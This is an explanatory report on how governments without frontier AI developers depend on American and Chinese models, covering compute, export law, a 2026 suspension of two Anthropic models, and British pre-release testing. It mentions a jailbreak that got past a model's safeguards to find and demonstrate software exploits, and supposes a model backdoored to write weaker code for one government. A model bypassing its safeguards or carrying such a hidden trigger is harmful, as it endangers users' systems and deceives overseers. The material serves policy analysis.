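# How national governments depend on foreign developers for frontier AI

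## Why most governments rely on a few foreign developers

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that train them. The best-known are the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. Chinese developers include Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Governments in other countries use these companies' models to draft and translate documents, write software and look for weaknesses in their own networks.

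The United States and China are the supplier states, which host frontier developers and have legal power over them. Almost every other country is a dependent state, which hosts no frontier developer and gets frontier models from abroad. Some dependent states, and the European Union as a bloc, are middle powers, meaning they have a large enough market, or enough money or influence, to bargain over AI.

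A government depends more on a foreign developer when only the developer holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power, or compute, can run the model to get answers or actions from it, which is called inference. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, while developers of closed models, including the most capable American ones, keep them and sell access as a service. Many governments have responded with sovereign AI, an effort to control some or all of the AI they rely on, from chips to models to use. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of these projects, and its *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts them in 67 countries.

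### From the ministry to the model

Suppose a finance ministry in a dependent state wants to use a closed model to summarise tax rulings. An official types a request into an application, which a local contractor may have written. The application sends the text through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another's services. The request goes to a data centre, where a cloud company's chips hold the developer's weights and run the inference. The answer comes back the same way, and the ministry never receives the model itself. Its contract may be with the developer or with a cloud company that resells the model.

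Developers often need cloud companies as much as ministries do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chips, data centres and money behind AI, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A ministry that uses their models therefore depends on at least two companies, usually both American, and on the government with authority over them.

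| Point on the route | Who controls it | Ways to stop the service | Ways to change it | Ways to watch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer | Withdraw the model | Replace it with a new version, or tighten its safeguards | Record requests and answers, as far as the contract allows |
| Data centre | Cloud company | Close the ministry's account, or the developer's | Alter price, capacity or place of processing | Keep stored data on its machines |
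| Interface | Developer or cloud company | Refuse an account or a country | Limit volume, filter requests | Log who asks, when and how much |
| Law over the companies | Supplier state | Order a withdrawal or require a licence | Make stricter safeguards a condition of access | Demand data from the companies |

When a government uses a foreign model through a foreign cloud platform, only the official and the application are in its own country. A second contract for the same model through another platform does not help much if a legal order falls on the developer. In June 2026, an American export control, a rule requiring a government licence before technology goes to foreigners, led Anthropic to switch off two models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that customers who reached the models through cloud platforms lost them at the same moment. The legal duty lay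 on the models' supplier, and the platforms could do nothing about it. A data centre inside the country's own borders would not have helped either if it served the same models from the same company.

Governments could also lose access to a model for commercial reasons. Woodward and Rogoyski, two security researchers at the University of Surrey, describe the developers as commercially fragile because they depend on investors' continued confidence, and say that some platforms might cease trading. Changes to a model can also cause harm while the service continues. If a ministry tests the summaries that one version produces and the developer then replaces that version, the test results no longer apply to the model officials are using.

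### How much of the frontier two countries hold

The usual figure comes from CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, which puts 90 per cent of the computing power for developing and running frontier AI in the United States and China. The index's April 2026 edition, as Woodward and Rogoyski cite it, also attributed all fifty of the top-ranked models to those two countries. The August update attributes "virtually all" of them to the two. The ranking comes from a public leaderboard on which users compare models' answers, so it measures which text people prefer and is a poor guide to other abilities, such as finding software flaws.

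CNAS took the 90 per cent figure from Epoch AI's June 2025 data on large clusters of chips. Epoch AI made a newer, lower estimate in October 2026, using customs records and domestic production. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. That leaves close to a fifth for all other countries, about twice what the older figure implies, but the two counts use different methods, so the difference isn't evidence of a trend. Measuring compute by location also overstates countries' independence, because foreign companies may own it. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, some of it outside the United States.

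The United States is also far ahead of China, with seven times its share of compute on these figures. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main hope for domestically made AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute in 2026 as the American designer Nvidia. A ministry that buys a closed service in practice nearly always buys it from an American company. China's influence abroad comes more from open-weight models.

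### Why the frontier is in so few hands

Training a frontier model requires chips that few companies can make. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that Nvidia accounts for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip. TSMC needs machines from the Dutch firm ASML, which Mulani (2026), in *Visions of Sovereign AI*, lists as the only maker of the lithography equipment for the finest circuits. Mulani also lists two Korean producers that dominate the fast memory AI chips need. Several states that depend on foreign AI developers are therefore home to suppliers that the Americans cannot do without. This gives those states bargaining power, but it does not supply Dutch or Korean data centres with chips, which go to the companies that can order them by the hundred thousand.

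SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, estimated that the servers alone for a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would cost more than $4 billion and that the cluster would need more than 150 megawatts of power. Woodward and Rogoyski give similar figures for 2026, $3 billion to $5 billion and 130 to 180 megawatts, though their source is a consultancy. Newer chips are faster and more expensive. SemiAnalysis estimates that a fully equipped rack of 72 GB200 chips costs $3.9 million, so 100,000 of these chips would cost about $5.4 billion.

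Few countries outside the two supplier states have investors who spend on this scale. The London think tank Chatham House puts private investment in British AI at $4.5 billion for 2024, which is roughly the cost of one cluster. The American total was $109.1 billion that year and $285.9 billion in 2025. OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

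One such cluster would also not put its owner at the frontier today. It would have in mid-2024, when the leading data centres held the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The same publication expected the most powerful site of 2026 to hold the equivalent of 1.4 million, and it estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. By November 2026 the largest site, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). At the typical rate, that capacity would cost about $46 billion. By comparison, the larger class of European "gigafactory" would have to reach at least 100,000 H100-equivalents under the preliminary plans in *AI Gigafactories Info session*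 (2026) from EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body. It would do so in a second phase that depends on funding from the EU budget for 2028 to 2035.

The quantity of electricity needed is a bigger constraint than its price. At the American price that SemiAnalysis assumed, the H100 cluster would use about $124 million of power a year. European industry pays roughly double, so running the same cluster in Europe might cost another $124 million a year, which is small next to $4 billion of servers. Finding enough power in one place is harder. The chips have to sit close together for fast connections, and New Carlisle's hardware alone can draw more power than the city of San Diego does on average. Grid connections and cooling plant take years to build. Some dependent states do have plenty of electricity. Chatham House names the Gulf states for their cheap fuel, and Canada, Sweden and Finland for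 their cold air, and thinks energy may be the middle powers' best source of leverage.

AI researchers are scarce and can move. In estimates collected by Woodward and Rogoyski, research staff account for between a quarter and a half of the cost of developing a frontier model, and American companies pay the most. The standard example is DeepMind, which grew with the help of British universities and research funding before Google bought it in 2014 for around $500 million. According to Chatham House, a steady stream of British AI specialists then left for the United States or for industry. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. That should help other countries keep researchers, though less so if those who stay have no large computing cluster to work on.

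Established developers also benefit from what they have learned from their own failures. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent most of its 2024 research compute on experiments rather than on the final training runs for its released models. A newcomer that raises only enough money for one large run must guess at choices that an established developer settled by trial. How long this advantage will last is debatable. A Google memo leaked in 2023 argued that no developer had a "moat", or lasting barrier against rivals, and the Chinese companies' progress partly supports that view. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford's annual survey, reported that American private investment in AI is 23 times China's, yet the best American model led the best Chinese one by less than three per cent on a public leaderboard in March 2026.

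This is the best evidence that money does not decide everything, and it might encourage a middle power. The numbers are clear enough to outweigh doubts about how widely it applies.

The investment figure leaves out state funding. China also has far more compute than any middle power. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total. That would put the total near two million, or about twenty times the minimum size of one of the larger European gigafactories. China's record shows that a country can stay close to the frontier with a seventh of America's compute, but it is weak evidence about whether a country with a hundredth could do the same.

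Revenue connects the other causes of this reliance. OpenAI has around a billion users, and in 2025 it split its compute about evenly between serving them and research. Customers' fees, and the investment they attract, pay for the chips it uses to develop its next model. OpenAI and Anthropic have added compute faster than the world as a whole, which Epoch AI attributes to rapid growth in revenue and funding. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much as those two companies. When a ministry subscribes to an American model because of the developer's lead, its fees also help, in a small way, to maintain that lead.

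### Who counts as a dependent state

To distinguish frontier developers from other companies that train large models, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training, taken from California's Senate Bill 53. A jurisdiction hosts no frontier developer if, according to published outside estimates as of 30 July 2026, no company headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model with at least that many operations.

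France and Canada are borderline cases. The French company Mistral AI and the Canadian company Cohere both train and release their own general-purpose models, but both fall below the line on estimated compute. Chatham House notes that Mistral still promotes itself as a frontier company. Compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, since a developer with better methods could build a stronger model with fewer operations. If Mistral's model is good enough for a French ministry's task, the ministry has a domestic supplier, which most dependent states lack, but if the task requires a frontier model, it has to buy from abroad like other dependent states.

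Other writers rank countries on a scale instead of dividing them into two groups. Mulani's scale covers energy, compute, chips, data, models and critical minerals. It places South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in a partly sovereign group, above the EU and Britain, and classes Israel, Singapore and Australia as largely dependent. The ranking is useful for judging which countries have something to trade, but it can mislead about access to models, because a country may score well on energy or chip equipment and still get every frontier model it uses from abroad.

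### Chokepoint and panopticon

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in general terms in their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*. Much of the traffic in global economic networks passes through hubs, and a state at a hub can use its position to coerce others. As Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the argument, the state can cut an adversary off from the network (the chokepoint effect) or monitor the traffic (the panopticon effect). Farrell and Newman's cases were internet infrastructure and the messaging system that banks use for international payments.

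In AI the hub is a handful of products and the data centres that serve them, and the "stop" column of the table above shows the chokepoint effect. The comparison with bank messaging is close but not exact, because a bank that leaves the messaging system can no longer reach the banks that stay in it, while a model works equally well however many customers use it. A ministry that switches models may lose some quality and has to adapt its software. Leaving should therefore be easier for a ministry than for a bank, but the other models of the same standard mostly come from the same country, and an order could cover them too. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that American developers draw a growing part of their revenue from foreign users and so have good commercial reasons not to cut them off, though a government can overrule those reasons.

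The American CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) of 2018 is the clearest example of the panopticon effect. It lets American authorities compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data, whether they store it there or abroad. Chatham House reports growing concern about the Act even among allies. It cites a white paper from November 2025 in which the Canadian government warned that Canada's data sovereignty is at risk if another jurisdiction claims and enforces legal control over data stored in Canada. China's rules raise a similar worry, since companies that store data within Chinese jurisdiction must make it accessible to the state.

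For an AI service, the data could include the requests themselves. A trade ministry that asks a model to test its negotiating position sends that position to a company's servers. How exposed the ministry is depends on what the companies keep, because they can't hand over data they haven't stored. The CLOUD Act also works through legal demands on particular companies for particular data, which is much narrower than the constant surveillance that "panopticon" suggests. Still, the ministry may have no way of knowing that a demand was made, whereas it would notice being cut off from the service within minutes.

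Moving the data centre does not solve this, because the Act applies to the company wherever its data centres are. The preliminary conditions for the European gigafactories therefore require subcontracting arrangements to be immune to non-EU extraterritorial laws. According to the EuroHPC JU slides that set out these conditions, international cloud companies could join as "anchor customers" and keep operational autonomy over their capacity on the site.

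## How the United States cut off and restored foreign access in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic switched off two models in response to an export control. The control was based on laws that Congress wrote mainly for goods, software and technical documents, and lawyers still dispute whether officials had the power to apply them to an online service.

### The tools of export law

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the US Commerce Department decides which civilian products with possible military uses need an export licence. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. These cover physical goods and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. They can apply even when nothing leaves the country. If an American company gives controlled technology to a French engineer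 in California, this counts as an export to France, known as a "deemed export".

BIS often makes these rules in public and takes comments from companies. It can also act faster by sending a single company a private "is-informed" letter, which immediately requires that company to have a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before issuing a broader public rule.

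The United States had tried once before to control models themselves. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, could buy advanced AI chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most other countries, including India, Switzerland and Mexico, faced caps on how many they could buy, according to Crouse (2025), *Trump Rescinds Biden’s AI Diffusion Rule, Huawei Chip Exports Crackdown Remains*. The framework also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Open weights were exempt, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*.

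The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the AI Diffusion rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* notes that BIS told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised to issue a formal notice and a replacement later.

The framework's control on weights would still have let a foreign ministry use a closed model as a service, because the weights would have stayed on the developer's servers. Governments could also look up their tier in advance. The June 2026 letter applied to the service itself, came without warning, and treated Britain and China the same.

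### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) were among those that tested Fable's safeguards before the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

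At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter as requiring an "individually-validated license" before any foreign national could have access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the letter.

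Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable. The company's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Ministries whose software ran on those older models were unaffected, but any that had switched to Fable 5 in its first three days had to switch back.

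| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The general public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for all foreign nationals | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts named organisations | No customers | Over 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Anthropic reconnects them |
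| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | No customers until the next day | The same American organisations |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | The general public | Selected partners |

The exemption of 26 June favoured American institutions. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter in which Lutnick dropped Mythos 5's licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The French government therefore still could not use Mythos 5, even though a French engineer at a listed American company could. Fable 5 remained unavailable, including to Americans.

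Lutnick withdrew the controls in a third letter on 30 June. In return, Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick again kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

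When the controls ended, foreign users of Mythos 5 still depended on Washington's cooperation. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published that day, that it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to more domestic and international partners. It announced the return of both models the next day, and Bove reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) that each was available again to its earlier users.

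Fable 5 came back with different safeguards. Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the behaviour that had worried officials, and acknowledged that it would also block harmless programming requests more often. An older model now answers the requests that the filter blocks. Two American parties had negotiated this change to a service that foreign governments' programmers also use.

### The security case and Anthropic's objections

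The letter followed a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and used it to identify flaws in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models, but he gave no evidence that any had.

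*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller defence by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said that a credible partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown that the jailbreak was serious, and that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He described export control as a reluctant last resort. Officials may also have had another motive. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that they also feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said nobody in government had raised the matter with it.

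Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other companies' models could find without any bypass. It said that if the government withdrew every model with such a weakness, no frontier developer could release anything. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in statute, with clear standards and technical evidence.

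Anthropic later tested the comparison and reported that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but independent opinion leaned the same way. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

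Hoefer separates two standards a government could use. Under the first, the government considers how much a model adds to what an adversary can already do, and Anthropic's comparison is close to decisive. Under the second, it considers only whether the model has a dangerous ability. Hoefer thinks critics dismiss the second standard too easily, because a government cannot take back an ability that has spread, and proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may come too late.

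The precautionary argument justifies a short halt better than it justifies what happened. On the Friday evening, officials knew that one safeguard had failed and that it protected a model Anthropic itself had described as too dangerous to release broadly. They could not yet know how far the bypass went, so stopping the service while experts checked was defensible. But the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, as a consistent policy on dangerous abilities would require. The letter also did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans, although an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. Export law covers only foreigners and foreign destinations, so the department used a tool that was poorly suited to the danger and put the legal burden on allies.

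Some observers suspected a political motive. In February 2026 President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to exclude mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons from its Pentagon contract. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the former Trump adviser Dean Ball, who could not tell whether the letter was legal warfare against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. Kahn also quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who argued on X that Anthropic had invited the action by advertising how dangerous its model was. The motive remains unproven, but if it was political, a foreign government's access could depend on a quarrel it has no part in and can't help settle.

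### Whether using a model counts as an export

When an official in Paris uses Fable 5, they send a question and receive text. To require a licence for that exchange, Commerce has to identify something the company exported. Rozenshtein considers three candidates: the model's weights, its answers and access to the running model.

Export law fits a model's weights best, because they are the technology itself. But the weights never leave the country when a developer serves the model from American data centres, as Reddie (2026) stresses in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. A control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees who handle them. It could matter more to governments that ask for a copy of a model hosted in their own country. Sending the weights abroad looks much more like an ordinary export than using servers in Virginia to answer questions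 from abroad, so local hosting could strengthen the American government's legal hold over the service.

Some answers might also count. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Working attack code could perhaps meet that definition, but a summary of tax rulings could not. To ban all foreign use on this ground, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate answers that met the definition from those that did not, which was the fact in dispute. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick's letter named the two models as the controlled items. The letter did not mention individual answers or say which controlled products they might help someone make.

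The third, access, is the broadest and the hardest to defend. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when the law firm Mayer Brown reviewed the case in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2016 BIS rule also requires that a "release" actually reveal the technology, so the possibility of obtaining it is not enough. Fable's users never see its weights, architecture or source code.

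The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. If enough questions can extract a model's abilities, then access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. The Harvard essay answers that the existing deemed-export rule excludes "object code", the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. This comparison is persuasive for ordinary use but less so for an organised campaign of millions of requests. A limit on bulk use would deal with such campaigns without cutting off a ministry that sends a few thousand requests.

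The letter cites two legal provisions, and both raise problems. One allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The other concerns diversion to military intelligence users in listed countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities provide a factual basis for fearing diversion, but finds no precedent for using this provision to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

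Congress may settle the doubt by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat it as a sign that current law does not cover such use. The bill is weaker evidence for this than BIS's own opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency may already have. If the Senate also passes the bill and the president signs it, the main legal objection to the June letter would largely cease to apply in future cases.

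No court ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to annul the directive, The Next Web reported. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Under the published rules, the case for treating access as an export is weak. That didn't help foreign customers in June, because a company facing criminal penalties complies within hours, and the first lawsuit was filed eleven days later.

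### Reactions in Washington and abroad

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June with twelve questions. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asked what evidence there was of a military intelligence risk and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities. It also asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice that the Act requires before the department controls an emerging technology. Other questions asked what criteria would end the restriction, who would decide, and whether other developers would receive similar letters. Foreign governments would have needed the same answers to plan.

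The letter took effect three days before G7 meetings in Evian, France, which Lutnick and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were due to attend. The other G7 governments met the Americans while a legal order barred them from the two models. Axios reported uncertainty among allies whose cyber capabilities had suffered from losing access. Ball found the policy incoherent because the administration favoured selling advanced AI chips to China while banning Britain from using America's best models.

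Outside the G7, the policy newsletter Technopolitik treated the episode as a question of sovereignty. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, observed that within a few weeks Washington had shaped the terms on which two of the most powerful models reached the market. The second model came from OpenAI and was not subject to an export order.

### GPT-5.6 and release by request

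On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced its next model, GPT-5.6. It had previewed the model's abilities to the government. At the government's request, it was releasing the model first to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with officials. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said the group appeared to be a small set of American companies. OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" and expected to make the model more broadly available within weeks.

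Commerce sent OpenAI no public order comparable to the Anthropic letter, so customers had nothing to challenge in court. The effect abroad was also less visible than when Anthropic switched off Fable 5, which users noticed immediately. A foreign ministry that receives a model several weeks after American companies loses no existing service, but during those weeks it may be defending its networks with weaker tools than some American organisations have. The delay matters most for models that can find software flaws, because attackers and defenders both gain from finding those flaws first.

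### Executive Order 14409 and the trusted partners

The request to OpenAI fitted a procedure that President Trump had set in motion on 2 June, ten days before the Anthropic letter. The White House had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, after a telephone call from Sacks. He reportedly raised fears that voluntary reviews would turn into licensing and slow American developers. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), published seventeen days before Anthropic received its letter, considered the draft about as mild as a serious response could be. It warned that without an orderly process, an emergency would lead the government to overreach.

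The version that Trump signed shortened the government's early access from 90 days to 30, as Lawfare reported. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build the system, which works in stages:

1. The agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations.
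2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who will have early access.

The order does not specify when the general public or a foreign government should get the model. Just Security points out that the 30-day period comes before release to the trusted partners, although press reports often described it as a review before public release. A model could then stay with those partners indefinitely. The order links their early access to the security of critical infrastructure, and it mentions American agencies, states, hospitals, banks and utilities but not allied governments. It does not forbid the US government and a developer from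 choosing a foreign partner, but it gives allies no right to be chosen.

The system is formally voluntary. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore identified possible gaps, since a developer could decline to take part or the definition of a covered model could be too narrow. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the order, and Anthropic later committed, in its settlement with Commerce, to give the government early access to its most advanced models.

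The progressive Center for American Progress and the more conservative Foundation for American Innovation both concluded that the arrangement was licensing in practice. The Anthropic letter supports that conclusion. A developer that has seen a rival lose its best product within hours has a strong reason to accept a delay when officials request one. OpenAI did so, though Axios reported that the company considered such reviews unsustainable. But two cases in one month are weak evidence of a settled system, and Anthropic has continued to sell powerful models abroad. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that by September Fable 5.1 was generally available, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences.

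The agencies have since completed the framework that the executive order required, but the administration has not published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported on 13 October that outsiders did not know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for bodies such as AISI, which had tested Fable's safeguards before the model went on sale. Dependent states could look up their tier in the Diffusion Framework, but they have no published text that sets out their current position.

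## What a government can check in models built abroad

Anthropic chose to let AISI test Claude Fable 5's safeguards before the model went on sale in June 2026. Governments without such an arrangement first got access to the model on release day, as ordinary customers. By then Anthropic had decided what to train the model on, which requests it should refuse and how its own staff would use it. Foreign governments had few ways to check any of those decisions.

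### From design to update

| Stage | What a dependent state can learn | From whom | Demand or ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Published safety policies and general plans | Developer | Ask |
| Training | Rough scale, and whatever the developer discloses about data and methods | Outside researchers, developer | Ask, except where a law such as the EU's AI Act requires documents |
| Use inside the company | Voluntary disclosures and leaks | Developer, its staff, the press | Ask |
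| Pre-release testing | Abilities and weaknesses of a nearly finished model | Its own testing body, or an ally's | Ask |
| Release | How the service behaves with its safeguards on | Its own tests as a customer | Neither, if the model is on sale there |
| Later updates | Changes in behaviour | Its own repeated tests, developer | Ask, or require notice in a purchase contract |

A dependent state knows least about the early stages of a model's development. Researchers can estimate a developer's computing power from its data centres, but this indicates a model's size only roughly and doesn't show what the model was trained on. Testing the finished model provides only some of the missing information. For example, if someone had trained a model to write weaker code whenever a request mentioned a particular government, testers who never mentioned that government would not detect this.

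Once a model is on general sale, a government can test it by opening an account and accepting the developer's terms. A ministry that wants tax summaries can learn most of what it needs this way, because it is testing the same service its officials will use. A government learns much less this way about what the model could do for an attacker who got past the safeguards.

A ministry has to repeat its tests after an update. When Fable 5 came back in July, for instance, a foreign ministry had to find out by trial and error which of its harmless programming requests the new filter blocked. A purchase contract can require notice of such changes, or that a version stay unchanged for some months, which gives a ministry a legal claim that it lacks at the earlier stages.

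### How AISI tests a model before release

The British government founded AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it is now a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave two reasons for having a public body test AI models: developers' own safety research followed no common standard, and only governments could run some national security tests, which require very sensitive knowledge. For example, to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon, a tester has to know which details are the hard ones, and states keep those secret.

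In a pre-release test, the developer gives the AI Security Institute (AISI) early access to a model. AISI's staff set the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and run each task many times because a model can fail at one attempt and succeed at the next. They then tell the developer about the weaknesses they found so that it can fix them before launch. In December 2024, for example, AISI published a pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's o1 that it had carried out with its American counterpart.

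The AI Security Institute (AISI) gets more access to a model than a paying customer does. It tests under what its *Incident Report* calls "deliberately permissive conditions", with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. With those filters off, testers can measure what the model could do for an attacker who had jailbroken it. Even so, a model that fails a task might have succeeded with better instructions or tools, so the tests can more easily prove that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one.

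The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal power to compel a company to share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI relies on developers' goodwill and that Parliament would have to legislate to change this. AISI has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, but memorandums of this kind usually record what the parties intend to do and don't create duties that a court would enforce.

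Developers have had reasons to cooperate anyway. They get free testing from specialists with access to secret knowledge, and they can tell customers that a government body examined the product. These reasons hold as long as AISI's findings stay useful and the company's own government doesn't object.

### What the tests have found

Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the AI Security Institute (AISI) with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-release work. AISI's public reports mostly describe trends across models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on two years of tests in areas that matter for national security and public safety.

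The clearest trend is in hacking. The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of the cyber tasks that a model can complete without human help, and found that it was doubling every eight months. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that by February 2026, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen below five months, and that the strongest models since then have improved faster still. Doubling every eight months is nearly a threefold increase in a year, and doubling every five months is more than a fivefold increase. AISI describes its set of tasks as narrow, so the figures do not show that models are improving at the same rate in everything an attacker does. Still, for a government deciding how quickly to repair its networks, they are more useful than a developer's general assurance that a model is safe.

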